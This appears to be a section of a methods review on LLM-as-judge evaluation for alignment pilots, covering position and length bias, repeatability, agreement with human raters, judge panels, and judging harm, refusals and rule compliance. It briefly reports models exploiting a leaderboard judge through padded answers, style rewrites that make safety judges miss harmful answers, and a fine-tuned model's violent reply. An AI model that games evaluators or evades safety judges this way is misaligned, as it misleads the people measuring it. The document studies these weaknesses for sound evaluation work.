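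Repeating a question with the answers in the same order won't reveal a judge's position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found repeat reliability of about 0.99 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, but position bias scores of 0.125 and 0.192. Position bias in one judge also doesn't imply the same bias in another, even within a model family. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance.

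The layout of the prompt can reverse position bias. When Zarei and colleagues put the news article before the two summaries and allowed no ties, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and the article first, a model whose summaries always came first would have won about 76% of comparisons against an equally good rival.

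The usual remedy is order swapping, in which the judge compares every pair twice, once in each order. Suppose the team in the example also has its judge compare A's and B's answers to the 100 prompts this way. B wins in both orders on 36 prompts, A wins in both on 24, and the winner changes with the order on the other 40. The team can count each inconsistent prompt as half a win for each method, which gives B a win rate of (36 + 20) / 100 = 56%. If it drops those prompts instead, B's win rate is 36 / 60 = 60%.

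The 56% is the better headline figure because it averages B's win rates in the two orders, so a bonus for one position cancels out if both methods benefit from it equally. The 60% covers only the prompts on which the judge was consistent, which makes a judge that flips constantly look more decisive than it is. Readers also need the counts of B wins, A wins and flips, because a judge that never flipped could also produce 56%. A sign test on B's 36 wins against A's 24, which counts each prompt once, gives p = 0.155.

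Randomising the answer order and judging each pair once needs half as many judge calls as judging each pair in both orders. It also removes position bias on average, but it leaves extra noise in the individual verdicts.

Letting the judge call a tie often fails to reduce flips on its own. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their simple prompt, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings, partly because judges chose a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. The tie option helped more when the judge rated four criteria separately and wrote an analysis of each summary first. Together, the analysis and the tie option cut disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with rating the same criteria without either. But the judges then called a tie in both orders on more than half of the comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%, which might leave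 a pilot of 100 prompts with ten or twenty usable verdicts.

### When length is part of the effect

Correcting for length makes sense if the extra words are padding, but in an alignment pilot they may be what the method was meant to add. Suppose method B teaches a model to warn people about dangerous drug interactions, which makes its answers safer but 40 words longer. A length-adjusted comparison estimates how B would do if its answers were no longer than method A's, and at that length there may be no room for the warning.

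In causal terms, length is a mediator, a step through which the method affects the verdict. The raw gap is the total effect of switching from A to B, including whatever B gains by being longer. The adjusted gap is a direct effect with length held equal. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, which is reasonable for a leaderboard that model developers can climb by padding their answers. A team can't use the regression to check whether that description fits its own pilot, because the regression includes only the number of words, not what they add.

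A judge's preference for longer answers is a problem if it is stronger than people's. AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people in their data had a similar preference, and the problem became clear only when models on the leaderboard exploited the judge. Conversely, the raw comparison could understate the benefit of a method that teaches a model to admit uncertainty. An LLM judge may mark the model down for hedging, while the human raters in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* went by whether the answer was correct.

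Since either result can mislead, a team should report both. For the pass/fail example, it can fit a straight line to the prompt-by-prompt scores of +1, 0 or −1:

score = α + β × (length of B's answer − length of A's answer)

The intercept α estimates B's lead when the answers are equally long. Suppose A's answers average 180 words and B's 220, the difference has a standard deviation of 40 words across prompts, and the fitted slope β is 1.5 points for every 10 extra words. The adjusted lead is then 9 − 4 × 1.5 = 3 points:

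| | B's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 9 points | −1 to +19 |
| Adjusted to equal length | 3 points | −11 to +17 |

The pilot is too small to conclude that length explains two-thirds of B's lead. The interval for the slope runs from −0.9 to +3.9 points per 10 words, so it is unclear whether longer answers did better at all. The adjusted interval is wider than the raw one because it includes this uncertainty. If B's answers had been longer by nearly the same amount on every prompt, with a standard deviation of 10 words instead of 40, the adjusted interval would extend about 40 points on either side, and the team would have almost no information about how B performs at equal length.

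An experiment can be more informative than the regression. The team could pad A's answers to the length of B's, read a sample to check that the padding adds no information, and have the same judge grade them again. If the padded answers pass more often than the originals, the judge is rewarding length. Someone would still have to read B's answers to find out how much of their extra text is padding.

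### Which debiasing strategies helped

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, counting a plain prompt as one of them. The others included panels of several verdicts, reference answers and various combinations. The main results cover four strategies. One swaps the order and calls a tie if the verdicts differ, another has the judge score five criteria, and a third asks for step-by-step reasoning. The combined strategy uses all three. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human ones on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench:

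| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swap | Criteria | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The combined strategy produced gains of 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Flash and 4.5 for Llama, but almost none for GPT-4o or Gemini Pro. The gains for Claude and Flash remained significant after correction for 20 comparisons. Claude's 7-point gain from reasoning alone remained significant under only one of the two tests. Some of Flash's improvement may come from calling more ties, since people called a tie in 24% of these comparisons and Flash with the plain prompt did so in only 4%.

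On 200 harder pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. Order swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%, largely because of the scoring: every pair has a correct winner, so a tie always counts as wrong. A team that counts inconsistent verdicts as half a win for each side avoids this loss of information.

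Better agreement with people didn't always mean less bias. Reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, but the combined strategy left Claude's at 0.73. The combined strategy also shifted four of the five judges towards longer answers. GPT-4o's length score went from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The individual shifts are uncertain, with only 50 pairs per judge. But if a team's method makes answers longer, this strategy could improve the judge's agreement with people while inflating the method's measured lead.

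## Studies comparing judges with human raters and with each other

Researchers can find out what can sway a judge by padding an answer or swapping the order in which answers appear. To find out how far its verdicts on ordinary answers can be trusted, they leave the answers unchanged and compare the judge's verdicts with its own earlier verdicts, those of human raters and those of other judges.

### Judging the same answers again

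In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict for that pair. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight pairs with rates above 20%. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. Their order also varied at random between repeats, so some of the variation in verdicts may come from position bias. At temperature zero, the judges' average rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

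A single verdict matched the judge's 50-repeat majority 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% required a majority of 11 repeats. The paper therefore recommends at least ten repeats per comparison. That makes sense when every pair needs the right verdict, but a pilot needs only the average over prompts, where flips in opposite directions partly cancel. With 100 prompts as unstable as these, two equally good methods and no ties, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points with one verdict per prompt and about 3.8 with unlimited repeats. Adding 75 prompts and judging each prompt once would also reduce it to about 3.8.

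Repeating a judgment also can't correct an error that appears in most of the repeats. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. The correlation with the average score from nine human raters was only 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen. LLaMA, the more consistent judge, overrated the answers by 23 points on average, compared with 10 for Qwen. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with the human scores.

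The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so these correlations are weak evidence of how well a modern judge would do. But the mismatch can occur with any judge, because repetition measures only how much chance affects a verdict. A judge that misreads the grading instructions in the same way every time will get a perfect score for consistency.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

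*Reliability without Validity* covers about 541,000 judgements by 21 judges from nine providers. The researchers collected the judgements in March and April 2026 on three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with expert preferences), JudgeBench (350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). They switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to judges with full reasoning enabled.

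For every judge, raw agreement with people was much higher than Cohen's kappa. The gap was 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench, and it averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-Bench, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

Chance agreement can account for only a small part of the MT-Bench drop, although the paper attributes the drop to it. With three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), two raters who ignore the content agree about a third of the time. Correcting 85% raw agreement for this gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, because the researchers left out comparisons that people called a tie when calculating raw agreement but appear to have included them when calculating kappa.

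If so, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement with ties included, which is close to GPT-4's figure in Zheng and colleagues' original study. The human experts in that study agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.44. A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench may therefore mean that a judge agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert would.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers and found that they rarely explain how they handle ties or cases where the judge declines to answer. The judge's agreement can be much higher when those cases are dropped than when all items are counted. Rao and Callison-Burch also show that five common statistics, including the Pearson and Spearman correlations, are always equal for pass/fail verdicts, so reporting several of them adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

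The ranking of the judges changed between benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Small changes in rank mean little, since the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51 and each has a standard error of at least 0.014, about twice the average gap between neighbouring judges. Llama's fall is too large to dismiss as noise, and it picked the correct answer in only 66% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Matching people's preferences and spotting errors are evidently different skills, and a team testing a method meant to reduce false medical claims needs a judge that can spot errors.

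Two of the judges combined near-perfect repeatability with strong position bias. A judge can also have a low position-bias score and poor repeatability, because the score measures only how far the first answer's share of wins departs from half. MiniMax M2.7 scored only 0.020, but reversing the order changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, close to the 19% for Qwen 3 8B, which scored 0.192. MiniMax's changes must have largely cancelled out, and many were probably random, since it had the lowest repeatability of the 17 judges tested for repeatability. Reversing the order changed more verdicts on the harder benchmark, an average of 17% compared with 10%.

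Measured length bias was tiny, with a correlation between the verdict and the difference in length below 0.011 for all 21 judges. The paper suggests that validation no longer needs to prioritize length bias when judges use a standard pairwise prompt. However, Soumik's padded pairs, which isolate length, are evidence against this for some judges. A correlation across ordinary answers can't separate a preference for length from real differences in quality. The correlations are also oddly small, because chance would typically produce values of 0.01 to 0.02 with this many comparisons even if length had no effect. A team whose method makes answers longer should still check its own judge for length bias.

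The paper ends with a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for anyone about to use an LLM judge:

1. Report kappa or a similar measure next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the judgements at least three times at temperature zero, with caching off so that the judge can't return a stored verdict.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
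5. If repeatability is above 0.95, make sure that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps take little effort and would catch many poor judges. However, they rely on human labels from public benchmarks, and none tests whether the judge's errors affect both methods equally in the team's own pilot.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on models

Item-level agreement, meaning agreement on single answers, depends heavily on the choice of measure and baseline. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also had a kappa in the human range. If a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, its correlation with human scores doesn't change, but its kappa falls.

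Comparisons with human agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. Researchers often measure how well the judge agrees with the pooled score of several raters, then compare that with how well individual raters agree with each other. This favors the judge, because a pooled score is less noisy than one person's score. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) instead measures how well one rater matches the median of the others, which is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, GPT-4 Turbo did significantly worse than people at grading summaries of code, even on the summaries where the human raters agreed most, so ambiguous cases can't explain the gap.

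System-level agreement measures whether the judge and human raters rank models in the same order. It can be high even when item-level agreement is poor, because random errors average out over many answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, compares human and LLM ratings of how models behave. On 300 single answers, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models improved agreement substantially, although it remained poor for deference.

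A pilot comparing methods A and B depends on system-level agreement for just one pair of models, which may be very similar. A judge that ranks a wide range of models well can still rank those two in the wrong order.

### A preregistered test with 4,000 human votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how often LLM judges agreed with human raters and with each other on the same data. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, judge prompt and analysis code before collecting the main results. They used 4,000 comparisons between answers from nine chatbots on Chatbot Arena, and each comparison had one visitor's vote for the better answer. Five judges were given every pair of answers in both orders, and if a judge's choice changed with the order, Han and Kim recorded a tie.

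To compare rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of chatbot pairs that the judge and the voters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column of the table converts it into a count:

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's tau | Chatbot pairs in the voters' order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
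| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

The median kappa was 0.22 and the median tau was 0.67. Han and Kim had predicted low item-level agreement and a median tau above 0.8. Two of the five judges fit the popular view that judges get single answers wrong but rankings right.

The kappas understate how well the judges agreed with voters. Han and Kim left out comparisons that voters called a tie, but the judges could still call ties, and each of those counted as a disagreement. A judge that called ties 15% of the time and matched every other vote would have a kappa of only about 0.74. The kappas imply that when the judges picked a winner, they matched between 54% (Luna) and 70% (Flash-Lite) of the votes. One visitor's vote is also a noisy measure of which answer most people would prefer.

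Some of the disagreement was systematic. Luna scored Anthropic's chatbots 25 points more favourably than the voters did, although Luna is an OpenAI model. The Opus and Sonnet judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine, while voters ranked it seventh. These larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. They may put more weight on correctness and less on presentation than casual visitors do, but Han and Kim had no data to test this.

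They also asked how many verdicts a judge needs. For 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear gap among voters (a win rate at least 10 points from 50%), they repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons. The table gives the number of pairs by the smallest sample size at which at least 95% of samples favoured the voters' choice:

| Source of verdicts | 25 | 50 | 100 | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
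| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (each) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on nearly every pair, often fewer than human voters needed, because their verdicts varied less than individual human votes. The other three judges each failed to settle on the voters' choice for 6 to 16 pairs. More verdicts won't help with a pair if the judge really prefers the other chatbot.

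A source can pass this test with 25 verdicts only if it favours one chatbot in at least roughly 65% of comparisons, so 25 is a poor choice of sample size for alignment pilots. In the example's head-to-head test, B's win rate was 56%, counting each inconsistent verdict as half a win. Even if that were the true rate, the team would need about 110 prompts for B to lead in 95% of samples, and more for the lead to be statistically significant.

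### Whether a second judge helps

A team without human labels may repeat its pilot with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this with their three low-cost judges, on the 23 pairs of chatbots for which the votes showed a significant winner. They counted a conclusion as replicated if both judges found a significant winner and it was the same one. Precision is the share of conclusions that matched the voters, and coverage is the share of the 23 pairs that received a conclusion at all:

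| Judges | Conclusions matching the voters | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 22 of 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Luna | 7 of 14 | 50% | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna | 7 of 8 | 88% | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 7 of 8 | 88% | 35% |
| Majority of all five judges | 20 of 21 | 95% | 91% |

On average, requiring a second judge raised precision from 80% to 90% (the 95% interval for the gain is 5 to 19 points). The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Adding Haiku would have spared a team that started with Luna six of its seven wrong conclusions, but a team that started with Haiku and added Luna would have lost 15 correct conclusions and kept its only wrong one. Neither team could have known without human labels whether adding the second judge would help.

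These results rest on a small number of cases. The gain depends entirely on Luna, which ran with its reasoning switched off, so a different setting might have removed the gain. Han and Kim didn't pair larger judges from different providers. After registering the study and seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, they made two changes, both of which they disclosed. They dropped a planned sixth judge because they hadn't opened the hosting account it needed, and they changed the rule for majority votes, which affected none of the hypotheses.

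When all three low-cost judges picked a winner, all three opposed the vote in 15.8% of comparisons, against 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Shared bias could produce this pattern, but so could noisy votes. If voters picked the better answer 80% of the time, three perfect judges would all oppose the vote in 20% of comparisons, while the calculation for independent errors would predict 0.8%. The same problem affects Arena's finding that voters agreed with a unanimous panel of twelve judges only 60.6% of the time. Measuring the judges' shared mistakes properly requires several human labels per item.

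### Panels that make the same mistakes

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of replacing one judge with a panel. The panel combined three small models from different developers and cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. Its kappa with human graders was higher than GPT-4's on three sets of factual questions. On one of them, Natural Questions, kappa was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4.

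The panel's advantage over its own members was much smaller. The best single member scored 0.749 on Natural Questions, and on another dataset it beat the panel, 0.873 to 0.867. GPT-4's poor result was partly due to its prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's errors did vary less across the models it scored, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, one of its members.

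Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a larger panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the correct answer. The measure is the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

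Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The denominator is the design effect for similar prompts, with judges in place of scenario variants. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39 between model families and 0.44 within them. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous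 sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Kohli also compared the panel with its best member. On the main dataset, the panel was 72.0% accurate and the best judge 71.8%, but the best judge was ahead by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two other datasets and by 2.8 points on RewardBench. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a team needs human labels to know which judge is best. The average judge on the main dataset was 67.5% accurate, so using the panel was safer than picking a judge at random. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt beat every individual judge. It did so even though the 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

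Shared errors also appear when judges grade open-ended text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted grade and write no explanation. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with human labels. On essays by language learners, their average weighted kappa was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with people. When one decision model was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models made the same mistakes. One possible cause is that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, which would mislead every judge in the same way.

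A second judge is still worth running in the example pilot because it costs so little; Han and Kim paid about $157 for their whole study. If the second judge puts A ahead, the team knows that B's lead depends on the judge. If it also puts B ahead, the lead is less likely to come from a quirk of the first judge, but it could still come from a bias that both judges share. Suppose every judge favours B by 6 points because B's answers sound more polished, and each judge's own quirks add or subtract about 3 points. A single judge would show a false lead of about 6 points, give or take 3. The average of nine judges with independent quirks would show the same false lead, give or take 1. A panel also wouldn't make up for having only 100 prompts.

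A team can use a panel's disagreements to decide which answers people should read, but this misses cases where every judge makes the same mistake. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this for factual claims by testing how often all the judges accept the same deliberately corrupted claim. It then checks high-risk acceptances against source documents, even if the judges agree. Han and Kim suggest the simpler remedy of having people label a small set of answers and seeing which judge matches them on the task at hand.

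## Judging harm, honesty and other alignment properties

Most of the human labels in those comparisons record which answer people preferred or whether an answer was correct. Alignment pilots usually measure something narrower, such as whether a reply helps someone commit a crime or flatters a user who is wrong. Sometimes the judge can decide from the reply alone, but in other cases it would need information about the world, the user or the model that isn't in the transcript.

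| Property | What a judge can find in the text | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Whether the model tried to do what the user wanted | Whether the instructions would work |
| Needless refusal | Whether the model declined | Whether the user had a legitimate reason to ask |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Praise and agreement | What the model would have told a user with the opposite view |
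| Honesty | Contradictions, and claims the judge knows to be false | Whether other claims are true, and whether the model had reason to know |
| Broad misalignment | Hostile or power-seeking statements | Whether the model would act on them |

A team can fill some of these gaps by giving the judge more material. Praise for an essay isn't sycophantic if the essay is good, so a single reply is weak evidence of sycophancy. If two users with opposite opinions ask the same question, a judge that reads both replies can see whether the model changed its answer to suit them.

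Honesty is harder to judge. If a model invents a plausible court case and the judge can't look it up, the judge can grade only how coherent and confident the reply sounds. A source document or a search tool helps the judge catch false claims, but a false claim may be an honest mistake, such as an error repeated from the training data. To tell mistakes from dishonesty, the team could ask the model the same question in a neutral setting and check whether its answer changes.

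In tests for broad misalignment, a model's reply can be alarming but hard to interpret. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* asked models to finish sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. A judge can easily grade the second reply as worse, but the reply doesn't show whether the model would behave violently as an agent or was continuing a story.

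### Error rates for harmful answers

*SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for models that take audio input, includes a useful check of its judge. Annotators labelled 500 answers without knowing which model wrote them, whether the safety method was on, or what the judge had decided:

| | Judge said safe | Judge said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People said safe | 271 | 43 |
| People said unsafe | 3 | 183 |

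The judge passed 86% of the safe answers and flagged 98% of the unsafe ones. Its Youden's J is 0.85, well above the running example's 0.6. According to the paper, topic cues led the judge to flag answers whose content was safe.

The paper concludes that its reported rates of unsafe answers are upper bounds, and that the safety method's benefit is "if anything, under-estimated". The second conclusion also requires false alarms to be equally common with and without the method. Suppose 20% of answers are truly unsafe in both conditions, and the judge wrongly flags 20% of the safe answers without the method but only 5% with it, perhaps because the method makes replies mention the topic less. The reported unsafe rates would then be about 36% and 24%. Both are upper bounds, but the 12-point improvement comes entirely from the difference in false alarms. Splitting the 500 labels by condition would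 show whether this happened.

Even a judge this accurate will raise mostly false alarms when unsafe answers are rare. In the labelled sample, 37% of answers were unsafe, and 81% of the judge's flags were correct. If only 5% of answers were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 27% of its flags would be correct.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave to harmful requests, many of them under adversarial attack. The safety judge StrongREJECT had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed that only 1,437 of them (22%) were. Most attack attempts fail, so an attack that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge thousands of chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. The paper finds that much of the reported success of some attacks comes from such errors.

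The paper then tested four other safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and reported that they did only slightly better than chance on average. That is a serious failure on difficult cases, but the sample exaggerates how badly the judges would do on ordinary ones. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the subset, so a judge that always agreed with it would flag the whole subset and score exactly 50%, however accurate it was elsewhere. Because people labelled only the answers StrongREJECT flagged, the study also can't measure how many harmful answers it missed.

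Error rates like these depend on what the researchers count as harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model partly complied, even if it added caveats or gave instructions that wouldn't work. A team that counted only answers that pose a real-world danger would label fewer of them harmful, so the same judge would raise more false alarms.

Changing an answer's style can also make judges miss more harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in several styles, and a human annotator's labels for the new versions almost perfectly matched those for the originals. One style raised three safety judges' miss rates on harmful answers by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points. Another style slightly improved the accuracy of every judge tested.

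In the running example, people would fail 46.7% of B's answers if the two methods were equally good. If B's style raised the judge's miss rate by 12 to 24 points, B would gain a false lead of about 6 to 11 points, which could account for the whole measured lead of 9 points. The judges in *Know Thy Judge* and *A Coin Flip for Safety* are mostly older models trained specifically to detect harm. A current general-purpose model may be less sensitive to style, but a team would have to check its own judge.

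*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) studied how models respond when the same request arrives in different forms, including other languages. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, an annotator labelled 185 answers: 75 in English, 55 in Chinese and 55 that mixed languages. The paper concludes that the judge was about equally reliable for each form.

Checking each condition separately is the right design, but groups of 55 are small. If the judge is right about 90% of the time, a comparison of two groups that size has 80% power only for differences in accuracy of roughly 16 points or more. The study also shows why researchers accept imperfect judges. A simple detector that searched for set phrases labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe answers and most of the soft refusals.

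### Refusals and regulated advice

Refusals are easier for LLM judges to recognise than unsafe advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer yes/no questions about each response, including whether it refused, was safe and gave warnings. One set of 300 requests covered automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another set of 56 covered violence, self-harm and other overt dangers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated every exchange into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same across languages.

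They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of ratings. For refusals in the overt-danger set, alpha was between 0.86 and 0.99 for every judge. For safety it ranged from 0.37 to 0.80.

For safety in the regulated-advice set, the highest alpha was 0.58, even though raw agreement was often nearly perfect. The judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. It gave almost every response the same verdict, so chance would produce about 98.5% agreement. GPT-4o-mini never varied its verdict. It had also written the responses, so self-preference may have contributed.

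The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the consistent verdicts were right. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, since the study used Google Translate, which could have altered or dropped a warning.

Some of the disagreement between judges was about policy rather than fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated-advice responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted them. A team whose prompts include questions about drug interactions would get very different pass rates depending on which of these judges it used, unless it told them whether careful medical advice is acceptable.

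The same problem affects needless refusal, because someone has to decide which requests deserved an answer. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues had the judges sort the regulated-advice requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe, Llama 3.3 70B labeled 81% of them safe and Gemma 3 27B labeled 13% safe. If a needless refusal is defined as a refusal of a safe request, a team could measure it on about 243 requests using Llama's labels and about 38 using Gemma's. People should make this decision, and they can do so before any model has answered.

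### Applying many rules at once

Many alignment methods train a model to follow a written set of principles, so the judge has to apply all of them. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether six judges reach the same verdicts when they see the rules all together as when they see them one at a time. They used 500 conversations and a simplified list of 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave.

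If breaking one rule counts as breaking the whole set, a judge's verdict on the set should match the strictest of its verdicts on the individual rules. The two differed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

Random error would produce some of that growth. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation in 2% of single-rule checks. If those errors are independent, the judge will find at least one violation in 68% of answers that violate no rule after 57 separate checks. A pilot that passes an answer only if it satisfies every item on a long checklist will wrongly fail good answers for the same reason.

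But Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on the same rule, where this doesn't apply. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the judge was nearly always more lenient when it saw the full list. With the full list, all six judges found fewer violations of a rule against pursuing goals other than the ones the model was given.

In two of the examples that Liao and colleagues published, the judge's verdict changed when it was given all 57 rules instead of one. In the first, an answer told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the full list. In the second, a slightly drunk user asked whether to take over the driving from a much drunker friend, and the model's answer was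 yes. GPT-OSS-120B classified this as possible encouragement of illegal behaviour under one rule, but as safe behaviour under the full list.

The second case shows that the lenient verdict can be right, because other rules can justify an exception. The study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it can't show which format is more accurate.

Rewording the judge's prompt didn't fix the inconsistency. Making the judge write a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict helped three of the six judges and made two worse. Training the judge further and rewriting the rules to make their interactions explicit each reduced the inconsistency.

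In a pilot, the practical danger is that a team tries both formats and keeps the one that favours its method. Choosing the format in advance prevents this, and a few dozen human labels could help the team decide which to use.

### How alignment papers checked their judges

Alignment papers increasingly check their judge, but often on something other than the main result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score every answer from 0 to 10, with higher scores for better-aligned answers. GPT-4.1-mini then rescored 100 answers from five models. Agreement between the two judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.63, just below the conventional minimum of 0.667. Their scores differed by 2.3 points on average, partly because GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of answers a 0 or a 10, while Haiku gave 39% of answers one of those scores.

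The main finding is that training on insecure code makes some models less aligned than training on secure code does. In the sample of 100, both judges gave the *insecure* models' answers higher scores, by 1.0 point for Haiku and 0.5 for GPT-4.1-mini. The check therefore can't support the finding, although the paper presents the judges' agreement as evidence of robustness. It doesn't refute the finding either, because the sample mixes models that showed the effect with models that didn't. The sample also deliberately includes about equal numbers of low, middle and high scores, which distorts any comparison of averages.

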